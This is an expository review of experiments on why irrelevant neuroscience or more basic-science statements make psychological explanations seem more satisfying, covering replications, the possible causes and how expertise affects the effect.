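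Experiment 1 gives some support to the idea that the appeal comes from people's beliefs about the brain and not from how brain research looks. Some explanations came with a colour image from a neuroscience journal, showing activity in the area the sentence mentioned, and a caption that added no information. If vivid images make an argument easier to process and therefore more convincing, the picture should have raised ratings further. It raised them by only 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The experiment didn't test the picture without the sentence, but the experimenters expected that a picture alone would have less effect than the sentence.

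The rest of the support comes mostly from ruling out other explanations, and it depends on how fair the comparison sentences were. Some of the hard-science sentences describe data without mentioning a cause. For mental imagery, students read that a linear function of distance gives the best fit to response times, and for infant arithmetic, that babies' eye movements follow a known mathematical law. The sentence for religious beliefs brings in quantum mechanics. Readers can see that a statement about activity inside a participant's head is more relevant to the participant's behaviour than these sentences are, even if they have no theory about brains and minds.

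The students who judged the sentences in isolation could not detect this difference, because they did not know which phenomena the sentences were supposed to explain. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that relevance could count as part of an argument's quality and that people who see the brain as the engine of the mind will inevitably find neuroscience more relevant. Those people are generally right, since the brain does produce behaviour.

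A fairer comparison would add superfluous material from psychology, which is as relevant to the mind as neuroscience but less admired. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues left this test for later work. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins came close to it by padding explanations with material about psychology. Explanations with neuroscience still scored 0.23 points higher at equal length, so relevance to the mind does not by itself explain the higher ratings. The comparison is imperfect because readers may notice that the padding repeats what they already know, whereas a brain region is at least a new fact.

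### A feeling of knowing the mechanism

Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) had participants evaluate flawed scientific studies, some of which were described with irrelevant neuroscience. According to the abstract, reproduced in Neurocritic's *The Smouldering Glances of Neuroscience Information* (2014), the neuroscience made people believe that they better understood the mechanism behind the behaviour. It had a smaller effect on their ratings of the article and the scientists. The analysis accounted for participants' scientific reasoning skills, thinking dispositions and prior beliefs about the claim. Length can't explain the effect, because the versions without neuroscience were equally long.

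This pattern is further evidence against the prestige explanation. If the added neuroscience raised ratings by making research look more impressive, people's ratings of the scientists should have risen at least as much as their sense of understanding.

Rhodes and colleagues suggest that neuroscience creates an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand how something works. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor give the example of bicycles, which most people understand less well than they think. The frontal-lobe sentence could easily produce this illusion because it names a part of the brain and connects it with the behaviour, as a description of a mechanism would, but leaves out the steps in between. A reader who doesn't look for those steps may feel that she now knows how the curse of knowledge works.

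Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins likewise suggest that readers may take the neuroscience for additional information about causes. The gain in ratings seemed larger to them when the text presented the brain as a cause. One item in the *Full Stimulus Set for Study 1* describes babies who watch two dolls go behind a screen and then look longer at the stage when only one doll is there. In the explanation with neuroscience, readers learn that the parietal lobe governed the babies' expectations, and they rated this version higher than the one without neuroscience. The explanation of the attentional blink mentions the frontal lobe in a separate sentence, and adding the neuroscience made no reliable difference to its ratings. Some participants complained that this explanation did not connect the frontal areas with the phenomenon.

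Causal wording can't be necessary, however. The brain sentences that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues used raised ratings even though they mostly reported only that some area was active. Readers may infer the causal link themselves when the text doesn't state it, but nobody in these experiments asked them whether they did.

### Unspoken dualism

Dualism is the view that the mind is separate from the body. Many people seem to reason as if it were true, though few defend it as a theory. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins mention an experiment in which people imagined a machine that could copy a person down to the last cell. Participants typically thought the copy would have the original's scars and illnesses, but were less sure about emotions and memories.

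*Are You a Closet Dualist?* describes the psychologist Paul Bloom's proposal about where tacit dualism comes from. People expect physical objects to move only when something touches them, but they expect other people to act on beliefs and desires. These expectations clash when someone reaches for a cup of coffee, because the hand is a physical object, yet a desire seems to have moved it. One way to resolve the clash is to conclude that minds are not physical.

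Sandoboe and Berent (2021), in *The seductive allure of the brain*, suggest that people like brain explanations because they tacitly regard the mind as immaterial. On this view, an explanation in terms of thoughts and desires implies that something immaterial moves the body, which causes a sense of conflict. An explanation in terms of the brain removes the conflict because one part of the body affects another. The preference for brain explanations should therefore be strongest for epistemic traits, which concern what a person knows or believes, because these traits seem least physical.

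To test this prediction, Sandoboe and Berent had participants diagnose clinical conditions using brain tests and matching behavioural tests. In two experiments, participants showed a stronger preference for the brain test when the condition involved an epistemic trait. A third confirmed that people regard epistemic traits as immaterial. In a fourth, the less material a trait seemed, the more surprise participants reported and the more they preferred the brain test.

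This is a more specific prediction than the brain-as-engine-of-mind hypothesis makes, and it succeeded. But the experiments do not yet show that dualism causes the seductive allure effect. Participants chose between diagnostic tests and did not rate explanations, so the experiments did not measure the effect of a superfluous sentence. Someone might also prefer a brain test for knowledge or beliefs because they think patients can fake answers more easily than brain activity. And the account depends on a sense of conflict that the experiments did not measure directly. Sandoboe and Berent describe the surprise in their fourth experiment only as "possibly" a sign of it.

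The available evidence on explanations does not support the idea that dualist beliefs account for the added sentence's effect. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues asked students whether they agreed, for example, that each of us has a soul separate from the body. The brain sentence did not raise ratings more among students who gave more dualist answers. Hook and Farah (2013), in *Look Again*, had earlier found little sign of a link between dualist beliefs and the appeal of brain images.

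A defender of the account can answer that questionnaires measure the wrong thing. Berent argues in *Consciousness isn't "hard"* that intuitive dualism is a bias people are often unaware of, and distinct from the philosophical doctrine. Someone who sincerely denies having a soul could still find mental causes strange. This reply is fair, but it rules out the simplest test of the account. Another test would have to measure tacit dualism in the same people who rate the explanations, or check whether a brain sentence raises ratings more for explanations of the curse of knowledge than for explanations of a perceptual phenomenon such as binocular rivalry.

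The null result on dualist beliefs is also a problem for the brain-as-engine-of-mind hypothesis, as Fernandez-Duque and colleagues acknowledge. People who believe that the mind is simply what the brain does should be especially impressed by brain sentences, but they weren't. Valtonen, Ahn and Cimpian (2021) argue in *Neurodualism* that people treat mind and brain as separate things that interact, but assume that the brain affects the mind more than the reverse. This view might reconcile the hypothesis with the null result, because such a person could agree with dualist statements and still think of the brain as the natural cause of behaviour. Agreement with ordinary dualist statements was only weakly related to this asymmetry, so a questionnaire about dualism would probably miss it.

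### Which causes survive

The experiments show that neither length, jargon nor the general prestige of science is the whole cause. Length added roughly 0.2 points in the experiments that measured it, and jargon may add a little. Hiding circularity can't be the main cause, because good explanations gain about as much as circular ones, though it probably contributed to the large gain for circular explanations in 2008.

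The remaining effect, about 0.2 to 0.5 points, depends on mentioning the brain. The best-supported account is that readers regard the brain as the proper cause of behaviour and so mistake a mention of it for a mechanism. Neuroscience raised ratings more than every substitute, which supports the first part of this account, and Rhodes and colleagues found that it increased readers' sense of understanding, which supports the second. No experiment has tested the two parts together. Dualism may be a deeper reason for the same preference, but so far the evidence for this comes from choices between diagnostic tests.

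All of these experiments used explanations of psychological phenomena, so they can't show whether the effect is specific to neuroscience or whether readers would respond the same way to any more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological.

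## Explanations that refer to a more basic science

Neuroscience is a more basic science than psychology, so adding a sentence about the brain to a psychological explanation may raise its ratings simply because readers like any explanation that mentions a more basic science. Psychologists call this proposed preference the reductive allure. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) tested it with explanations from six sciences.

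### The order of the sciences

The six sciences, from least to most basic, are social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. The most immediate explanations in each science are supposed to come from the next more basic one. Ammerman, who described the study for the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the researchers based the order on which fields cite each other most. Hopkins told him that the order was also "partly intuitive", since mental activity depends on the brain, the brain on cells, cells on chemistry, and chemistry on physics.

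A reductive explanation accounts for something in terms of its smaller parts or more basic processes. Some philosophers use a stricter definition, in which a science reduces to a more basic one only if its laws follow logically from the laws of the more basic one. Reduction is easier between some sciences than others. Weisberg and colleagues (2018) explain that a molecule is by definition made of atoms, so a chemist can translate a statement about molecules into one about atoms fairly directly. A belief isn't defined as a particular group of neurons, so reducing psychology to neuroscience would require additional laws that connect mental states with brain states, and researchers don't agree on what those laws would look like.

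Many good explanations are reductive. Weisberg's example, as Ammerman reports it, is that anyone explaining how a car works must eventually describe its components. People who have often learned from such explanations may come to expect any mention of a lower level to be informative, even when the explanation doesn't connect it to what they want to understand.

If the seductive allure effect comes from a general preference for explanations that refer to a more basic science, adding a statement from the next science down should raise ratings in all six sciences. If it comes from something special about minds and brains, ratings should rise only in psychology.

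### The 2016 experiment

Hopkins and colleagues used 24 phenomena, four from each of six sciences. Each had a good explanation, which came from researchers or textbooks, and a bad one, which either restated the phenomenon or added information that couldn't explain it. They wrote each explanation in two versions, one that stayed within the phenomenon's own science and one that included a statement from the next more basic science. Physics has no more basic science, so its reductive versions mentioned smaller particles or more fundamental forces, such as vibrating molecules in place of friction. Experts in each field confirmed that the added statements explained nothing further.

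One of the biology items concerns male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females. They also bob faster when they see another male, even if no females are around. Participants read one of four explanations, paraphrased in the table.

| | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology only | Males are territorial. They see other males as a threat and bob their heads more, which is a sign of aggression. | Males are looking for mates. They notice other males and bob their heads more, which is common in the mating season. |
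| With chemistry | The same, plus: aggressive behaviour goes with raised levels of testosterone and other hormones. | The same, plus the same sentence about aggression and hormones. |

The versions without chemistry also contained filler, such as a remark that head-bobbing is typical of this species. The filler kept the four versions within four words of each other, so length could not explain a difference in ratings.

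The hormone sentence, however, is more relevant to the bad explanation than to the good one. The good explanation already attributes the head-bobbing to aggression, so the sentence only adds a chemical correlate. The bad explanation doesn't mention aggression until the hormone sentence. A reader who combines the two can correctly infer that the males bob their heads because they are hostile to each other. At least for this item, it would be partly reasonable to rate the bad explanation higher when it includes the chemistry.

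The experimenters excluded 60 people for failing attention checks, which left 147 Mechanical Turk workers and 112 undergraduates. Each person rated the quality of 12 explanations from −3 to +3, one good and one bad from each science. Either all 12 explanations a person rated mentioned a more basic science or none did.

| Average rating | Own science only | With the more basic science | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
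| All explanations | 1.04 | 1.26 | +0.22 |
| Social science explanations | 1.13 | 0.90 | −0.23 |
| Good explanations (Mechanical Turk) | 1.71 | 1.80 | +0.09 |
| Bad explanations (Mechanical Turk) | 0.52 | 0.99 | +0.47 |

The overall gain of 0.22 points is almost the same as the gain from a brain sentence in the 2015 experiment that controlled for length. It is small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and it is less than a fifth of the gap between the ratings of good explanations (1.76) and bad ones (0.53). The gain estimated by the statistical model was 0.21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42, so the data are consistent with a gain of nearly half a point or one too small to matter.

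Among the Mechanical Turk workers, bad explanations accounted for most of the gain, as they had among the novices in 2008. Among the undergraduates, the gain did not depend reliably on the quality of the explanation.

### Whether psychology stood out

The estimated gain varied between the sciences. Psychology had the largest, 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.71), and the only one that was statistically significant on its own. Ratings also rose in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, but each gain fell just short of statistical significance. Since the average over all six sciences was 0.22, these four must have gained about 0.28 points on average.

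Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the preference is general but strongest when neuroscience supports psychology. The evidence that it is general is better than the evidence that it is strongest for psychology. Five sciences showed similar gains, which would be unlikely if only psychology benefited. But the interval for psychology easily includes 0.28, so its lead over physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience may be due to chance. When the experimenters compared neighbouring sciences, only psychology and social science had significantly different gains.

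The result for social science is harder to reconcile with a general preference for more basic sciences. Adding psychology to an explanation of a social phenomenon lowered the average rating, even though psychology is the more basic science of the two. Prestige doesn't explain this either, because participants rated psychology above the social sciences on a combined measure of rigour, difficulty and prestige. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people dislike explanations at the level of the person. That would explain why psychology didn't improve explanations of social phenomena, and why readers preferred explanations of behaviour that referred to a more basic science than psychology.

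The abstract of the journal article on this research, reprinted in Language Log's *literally changes your brain*, states that the effect occurs across several disciplines "whenever the explanations include reductive information". "Whenever" is too strong, given the drop for social science. Ammerman likewise reports a significant preference "across all sciences", but the conference paper's separate analyses found a significant preference only in psychology.

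### Which methods people think a question needs

The 2016 experiment could not show how basic a science people want an explanation to refer to, because each added statement came from the science one level more basic. It also did not rule out that some added statements actually improved the explanations. In 2018, Weisberg and colleagues avoided both problems by leaving out the explanations.

They gave 82 people (40 undergraduates and 42 Mechanical Turk workers) descriptions of phenomena from the same set, leaving out physics. For example, when people have to say the first word that comes to mind, very quick answers tend to sound like the prompt, while slower ones tend to be similar in meaning. Participants read the question "Why does timing affect the type of words people associate with a target?" and chose which methods could help scientists answer it. The six options, one for each science,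 were analysing atomic structure, chemical composition, tissue samples, neural activity, human behaviour and society-level statistics. Participants who chose more than one then picked the best.

When participants could choose every method they thought useful, they chose methods from the phenomenon's own science (46% of choices) about as often as methods from more basic sciences (45%). When they had to pick the best method, they preferred the phenomenon's own science, 58% to 39%. They rarely chose a method from a less basic science in either case. Their interest in more basic sciences also fell quickly as those sciences got further from the phenomenon's own.

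| Distance of the method below the phenomenon's own science | Chosen as useful | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 54% of trials | 31% of trials |
| Two levels | 21% | 6% |
| Three levels | 4% | 1% |

People look for explanations in the science a question belongs to or in a slightly more basic one, which is roughly where scientists look. They don't think the best answer to every question comes from physics.

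When participants picked the single best method, they were more likely to choose the next more basic science for psychological questions than for questions in social science, biology or chemistry, with odds about 1.5 times the average. They were also less likely than average to pick the study of behaviour as the best method for a psychological question. But when they could name every useful method, they did not favour neuroscience for psychology any more than they favoured the next more basic science elsewhere, and they chose the study of human behaviour more often than any other method. People seem to think that brain research often gives the best answer to a question about the mind, but not that psychology is useless without it.

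This last result conflicts with the explanation that Hopkins and colleagues gave for the social science ratings. People who dislike explanations at the level of the person would be expected to avoid psychological methods, but these participants were willing to use psychology to investigate social phenomena. In 2016, a psychological statement had made explanations of such phenomena look worse, perhaps because the particular statements in the four social science items were unconvincing.

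The choices for neuroscience also suggest that people order the sciences differently from the experimenters. For questions about neuroscience, participants chose tissue samples, the method that stood for biology, as the best method on only 1% of trials. They were more likely than average to go down two levels, to chemistry. Many people may already think of the brain as biology. If so, some of the "next science down" statements in 2016 were not one step down for their readers.

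The researchers acknowledge that the 2018 results are somewhat at odds with a strong preference for reduction. They still lean towards a general preference, because people usually meet finished explanations one at a time rather than choosing between methods. This is a reasonable argument about everyday life, but the two studies may also measure different things. Someone can know that atomic structure has nothing to do with word association and still feel that an explanation is more complete when it includes a more basic fact. The 2018 study tested people's judgement about where to look for an answer, and that judgement was good. The researchers also removed the lizard item from their analysis because participants treated it unlike the other biology items. They suggest this happened because it concerns a whole animal's behaviour and so resembles a psychology item.

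### Later attempts to find the effect

In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) report three online experiments at Gettysburg College that did not reproduce the reductive allure. They preregistered all three, recording their plans before analysing the data so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Their materials and procedures were similar or identical to those of the original study, so a change of wording or task is unlikely to explain all three failures.

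The team first presented three preregistered tests, apparently the same ones, on a conference poster. Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, looked for the effect separately in politicised and apolitical topics, and among conservative and liberal participants, and found no differences. This makes it less likely that some readers' fixed views on political subjects hid a real effect.

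Wilson and colleagues conclude that the effect of reductive text may be weaker than psychologists thought and may be changing over time. The first suggestion fits the original data well. The 2016 confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.10 points. If the true gain were exactly the 0.21 points that Hopkins and colleagues estimated, an identical experiment with 259 people would find a significant gain only about 54% of the time, and three such experiments would all miss it about one time in ten. With about 480 people, each experiment would have an 80% chance of finding the gain, and all three would miss it less than 1% of the time.

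The true gain may well be half as large as the 2016 paper reported if chance inflated that first estimate. In that case, three experiments with 480 people each would all fail to detect it more than a third of the time, and a single experiment would need about 1,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Failures to replicate in samples of a few hundred are therefore strong evidence against the reported gain, but weak evidence that there is no gain at all.

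An independent experiment did find a small gain. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, showed three psychology items and three physics items from the 2016 set to 525 people recruited through Prolific, another website for paid participants. The first two items were examples of a good explanation and a bad one, and the analysis covered the other four. Among those four, each participant saw one good and one bad explanation with the more basic science, and one of each without it. This within-subjects design is more sensitive than the one from 2016.

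Participants found explanations with reductive details more satisfying. The estimated gain was 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.16), compared with 0.46 for good explanations over bad ones. In both this study and the 2016 one, the gain from referring to a more basic science was roughly a fifth of the gain from a good explanation. The gain from reductive details was about the same for good and bad explanations. The analysis pooled psychology and physics, so it can't show whether physics items alone would have produced the gain.

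Together, these results suggest a preference that is real but so small that ordinary samples often miss it. Wilson and colleagues also raise the possibility that the preference changed over time, but this has less support. Liquin and Lombrozo submitted their paper in March 2021, and two of the Gettysburg authors were students who graduated that year, so the two teams probably collected some of their data at around the same time. Public attitudes would have had to change very quickly to explain why only one team found the effect.

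The 2016 study also has a failed replication, from a student project at Stanford. According to FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, adding a more basic science had no significant effect (p = .376). The difference between good and bad explanations wasn't significant either (p = .062). In the 2016 study, that difference was more than five times as large as the gain from adding a more basic science, and it appears in nearly every experiment of this kind. The student's study was probably too small or had inattentive participants, so it provides little evidence about the much smaller effect of adding a more basic science.

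The three Gettysburg experiments are stronger evidence than the student project, and they are a good reason not to treat the reductive allure as established for science in general. They cast less doubt on the effect of adding a brain sentence to a psychology explanation, because several teams have found that effect, with larger gains.

### How a circular statement can be useful

Most of this research assumes that readers make a mistake when they prefer an explanation with an uninformative lower-level statement. Meyer and Keil (2024) dispute this in *Circular but Suggestive*. Frank Keil also co-wrote the original 2008 paper.

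A reductive tautology is a circular explanation that restates a phenomenon in the terms of a more basic science. One example is the explanation that vocal cords change pitch by changing the frequency of vibrations in the air. A change in pitch is a change in frequency, so this doesn't explain how the cords produce it. They do so when muscles in the throat stretch or shorten them.

Meyer and Keil argue that the circular statement is still useful because a listener assumes that the speaker chose those words for a reason. The mention of frequency suggests that the explanation should address how a cord can vibrate faster or slower. This directs attention to physical properties such as length and tension, and away from, for instance, the singer's intentions. They compare it with learning that a car runs on electricity, which doesn't explain how the motor works but rules out many kinds of engine.

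On this account, the statement could help even a reader who already knows that pitch is frequency, because she learns which of the facts she knows about sound is relevant.

In their first study, 260 people rated how much insight they got from one-sentence explanations of refrigerators, liquid crystal displays, pupils and vocal cords. Some were same-level circular statements ("making the human voice sound either at a higher register or a lower one"), some were reductive tautologies, which restated the phenomenon in more basic terms, and some gave the real mechanism. On a 100-point scale, reductive tautologies scored about 12 points higher than same-level circular statements, and real mechanisms scored about 20 points higher than those same statements. Restating the phenomenon in more basic terms therefore raised ratings about three fifths as much as explaining it did. Because each explanation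 was a single sentence, the result can't be due to readers overlooking the circularity among other details.

In the second study, 89 people each rated two reductive tautologies. They tended to find a statement more insightful when they thought it narrowed down the possible mechanisms (a correlation of 0.50) or would help them search for more information (0.42). Both correlations fit the theory, but they would also appear if some people give higher ratings than others on every question.

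The second study also asked people whether they had already known the content of each statement. Meyer and Keil reason that if readers were merely impressed by scientific language, those who already knew the content should have found it empty. Prior knowledge made no detectable difference. But only 32 of the 178 ratings came from people who said they had already made the connection, and they said so after reading the statement, when it may have seemed obvious in hindsight. A further analysis gave Bayes factors of about 0.8, which hardly favour either answer, so it remains open whether prior knowledge makes a difference.

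### When the defence fails

A restatement helps only if it points to the right level. Meyer and Keil give the example of a refrigerator that cools air by slowing down its particles. This is true, since cold air is air whose particles move more slowly, but someone who starts thinking about single particles won't discover how a refrigerator works. Participants rated the refrigerator item lower than the other three. They may have sensed the problem, but Meyer and Keil note that nobody has tested whether people can tell helpful tautologies from misleading ones.

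The defence also doesn't apply to most of the sentences in the earlier experiments, which usually add a separate fact instead of restating the phenomenon. For example, the frontal-lobe sentence about the curse of knowledge doesn't rule out any explanation of why people guess too high. The hormone sentence about the lizards is more useful because it favours aggression over courtship as the explanation. Whether a reader is wrong to prefer an added sentence therefore depends on the sentence, and can't be determined from an average over many items.

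Jargon can make a circular explanation more satisfying even when it doesn't narrow down the possible mechanisms. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One experiment included explanations of why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was that crushing the candy can result in visible light, and the jargon version also mentioned colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves. Across the topics in that experiment, jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points, from an average of 2.81. It had no reliable effect on satisfaction with explanations that already contained a mechanism.

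They then replaced real terms with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis". Circular explanations with the invented words were still more satisfying than those without them. "Dryholysis" may still suggest a chemical answer because it sounds like chemistry, but it refers to nothing, so a reader who takes it as a clue could be right only by luck.

Cruz and Lombrozo think that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. Participants rated circular explanations with jargon as having smaller gaps, and this statistically accounted for the whole gain from the invented words. When jargon replaced part of a circular explanation instead of lengthening it, people found the explanation more satisfying but harder to comprehend. They are unlikely to have gained much insight from text they understood less well.

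Liquin and Lombrozo found a similar mismatch with reductive details. Participants thought explanations with such details had taught them more about the phenomenon, and this belief statistically accounted for all the extra satisfaction. But they remembered these explanations no better than the ones without the details. To test whether such a belief can cause satisfaction, the experimenters later told people, falsely, that an assessment had predicted which explanations they would learn most from. Participants found those explanations more satisfying. The memory result doesn't quite address Meyer and Keil's argument, however, because someone could recall the text no better and still have a clearer idea of where to look for the mechanism.

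Having readers try to use what they have read would give better evidence. Meyer and Keil predict that if the insight is genuine, people with more time or a stronger incentive to evaluate a reductive tautology should find it just as insightful. But Cruz and Lombrozo found that after participants tried to write their own explanation, their satisfaction with circular explanations containing jargon fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with those without jargon rose slightly. A similar drop occurred when people tried to answer a follow-up question.

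This counts against the defence, but not decisively. The experiments used technical terms in general, not only those from a more basic science, and a hint about where to look can be useful to someone who can't yet explain the phenomenon. Meyer and Keil propose testing the defence more directly by giving people a reductive tautology and checking whether it helps them search for the real mechanism.

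## Which readers are swayed

An average gain can come from a small effect on every reader or a large effect on only some. The 2008 experiments suggested that expertise protects readers, but their expert group was small and older than the other groups, so later researchers compared readers in larger samples.

### The curse of knowledge in a lecture hall

Julia Fischer teaches a compulsory course on good scientific practice to second- or third-year biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen. Since 2008 she has used the curse-of-knowledge item in a session on science communication, giving each student one explanation to rate from −2 to +2. Väth and colleagues, including Fischer, analysed the ratings of 887 students from 2008 to 2022. They left out 2020 and 2021, when the exercise moved online and students rated more than one explanation.

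| Students' average rating | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| Circular explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 | +0.11 |

The brain sentence made the good explanation much less satisfying to the students and barely changed their ratings of the circular one. The 2008 experts had responded in the same way, but the students' drop was larger relative to the scale (14% of its range, compared with 10%). The researchers ran no significance tests on these ratings. But with about 220 students per version and a standard deviation of around 1.2 points, the standard error of each change would be about 0.11 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the small rise in the circular explanation's rating could easily be.

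The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact averages. A later passage in the paper gives the classroom averages as 1.56 and 1.00 for the good explanation and −0.33 and −0.40 for the circular one. It also gives four averages for the same item in the online experiment, and three of them are identical to numbers in the table above, so the researchers may have confused two sets of results. Either way, the good explanation scored about 0.55 points lower with the brain sentence.

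The pattern varied considerably from year to year and became stable only after about 400 ratings. Individual classes were small. The 2019 class, for example, had 48 students, or about 12 for each version. The researchers attribute the earlier swings mainly to chance because they saw no systematic change over the years. This is weak evidence against Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that the appeal of more basic sciences is changing over time, but classes of this size could not have revealed a modest trend.

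The undergraduates may have responded like neuroscience experts because they were studying biology, and a course on good scientific practice may have made them more critical than usual. The wording of this item may matter more, since its sentence about the brain suggests a cause that competes with the real explanation. Online participants with a similar education also gave their highest ratings for this item to the good explanation without neuroscience. This is weak support, because only 16 to 32 people rated each version of an item online.

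### Six levels of expertise

The classroom results led Väth and colleagues to preregister and run the online experiment. They had hoped for 1,000 participants but had 584 when time ran out, and 430 of those rated at least one explanation. Participants came through links on social media, in emails or on websites. The 430 participants rated at most four explanations each, giving 1,624 ratings of the 18 items from 2008.

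Before rating any explanations, participants reported their expertise on a scale from 0 (no high school diploma) to 5 (a postdoc, lecturer or professor in neuroscience or a related field). The researchers expected but did not find a three-way interaction in which expertise would both widen the gap between good and circular explanations and weaken the effect of the brain sentence. Good explanations scored higher than circular ones at every level of expertise, and the brain sentence did not change that gap.

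The effect of the brain sentence depended on expertise (χ² = 17.0, p < 0.001). The chi-square value measures how much worse the model fits when this interaction is left out, and chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 10,000 tries. The paper reports the interaction as a single coefficient, which is hard to interpret, but its estimates can be converted into an effect for each level of expertise. The last column below shows how much the brain sentence multiplies the odds of a higher rating, with 1 meaning no effect.

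| Level of expertise | Participants | Effect of the brain sentence on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| 1: high school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
| 2: general university degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| 3: degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| 4: PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| 5: postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

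A good explanation also doubles the odds compared with a circular one. For someone with only a high school diploma, then, an irrelevant mention of the brain added about as much to an explanation as an actual mechanism did. People who worked in neuroscience marked down circular explanations that mentioned the brain, whereas the 2008 experts had rated such explanations about the same with or without the mention.

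The model behind these figures treats the six levels as equally spaced and fits a straight line through them, so the estimates at the two ends, where there were few participants, partly reflect the people in the middle. The researchers saw no sign in their plots that the line fitted badly, but a straight line would miss a moderate bump, such as a peak among people who know a little neuroscience.

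The lower levels of the scale measure general education, and only the top two require training in neuroscience or a related field. The effect nearly disappears below those two levels, among people with a degree in the natural sciences. The experiment therefore can't show whether knowledge of the brain, scientific training in general, or more years of education protects readers. Age could also explain the difference, since participants were between 16 and 83, and some of those without a diploma may have been teenagers still at school. The researchers recorded age but did not include it in their analysis.

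Expertise did not help people recognise a circular explanation. Average ratings were 0.89 for good explanations and 0.20 for circular ones, a gap the researchers found surprisingly small, and some experts with several years in academia rated circular explanations +2 or +3. The researchers suggest that experts overestimate their understanding of their own field and so fail to notice that an explanation is missing. A simpler reason may be that only 84 participants were in the top two levels of expertise, and each rated at most two good and two circular explanations, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

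Ratings depended about as much on the phenomenon being explained as on the quality of the explanation. On the model's scale, good explanations scored about 0.7 above circular ones, while the 18 items had a standard deviation of 0.55. Two random items would differ by about 0.6 on average, and the highest- and lowest-rated items differed by 1.75. The 2008 paper reported that participants tended to respond similarly to all 18 items. The variation online is a reason to be careful with any result that depends on a single item, including the 887 classroom ratings.

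### Training in the right field

Comparing people who are equally educated in different fields can separate the effect of general education from that of relevant knowledge. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate-level training in one of six sciences or in philosophy to test whether expertise makes people less attracted to irrelevant statements from a more basic science. Philosophers are a useful comparison because they learn to evaluate arguments but need not know any of the sciences.

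According to Väth and colleagues, the experts in this study rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. That gap of 2.19 points is about three times the gap in the Göttingen online experiment. People with graduate training can evidently tell good explanations from bad ones when the materials allow it, but these averages don't show whether experts resist irrelevant statements only in their own field. If they do, they are probably using specific knowledge, such as what the frontal lobe can and can't explain, and a chemist would be as easy to impress with neuroscience as anyone else. If they resist such statements in every field, they must have learned a more general habit of checking what a statement contributes.

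The evidence from students suggests that a little relevant training is not enough to prevent the effect. The 2008 students did no better after their neuroscience course. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues recruited students from both an introductory psychology course and a physiological psychology course, which covers the biological basis of behaviour and is taken mostly by psychology majors. The brain sentence had a similar effect on both groups in all of their experiments. However, each physiological psychology group had fewer than 30 students, so the experiments could have missed a modest difference.

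Some knowledge might even make the effect stronger. *The public find articles about education more convincing* (Jarrett, 2018) describes an experiment in which Soo-hyun Im and colleagues gave 245 members of the US public short articles about the psychology of learning. Readers found the articles more credible when they included both a claim about the brain and a brain scan. The gain was larger among readers who were more familiar with educational topics and among those who knew more neuroscience, although none of them knew very much neuroscience.

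The neuroscience claims added to these articles came from real studies. One article explained that people remember trivia answers better when they are curious about them, and the version with neuroscience added that curiosity was linked to activity in brain areas involved in motivation. Jarrett points out that this is arguably relevant evidence. If so, better-informed readers may have been right to give it more weight. The articles with neuroscience were also longer, and readers who like the subject may enjoy reading more about it. The results therefore don't establish that people who know a little are the easiest to fool, or that only real experts are safe.

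### Thinking styles, beliefs and age

Cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before accepting it, is the trait that researchers have tested most directly. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that it did little to protect their students, although they warned against reading much into the null result in their first experiment, where more reflective students were not even better at spotting circular explanations. If reflection protected readers, it would correlate negatively with how much neuroscience raised their ratings. The correlations reported for the first three experiments were 0.10, 0.04 and 0.09. Their average is 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.20, so any protection must be very weak.

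Scores on their test of abstract logic, by contrast, correlated with the gain at −0.08, −0.24 and −0.05, an average of about −0.12 (roughly −0.25 to 0). Students who were good at formal reasoning may therefore have been slightly harder to sway. Noise in the students' individual gains probably pulls both estimates towards zero. The combined figures are only approximate because the third experiment measured the gain against hard-science sentences instead of no added sentence.

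The evidence on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, is indirect. Rhodes and colleagues, in *Explaining the alluring influence of neuroscience information on scientific reasoning* (2014), found that neuroscience increased readers' sense of understanding even after controlling for thinking dispositions, so differences in these dispositions don't produce the effect. This finding doesn't show that the effect is equally strong in people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. Showing that would require testing whether need for cognition changes the size of the increase.

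Beliefs about the mind have not predicted susceptibility either. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues asked about dualism, free will, genetic determinism and religion, and found that none of these beliefs correlated with the allure of neuroscience.

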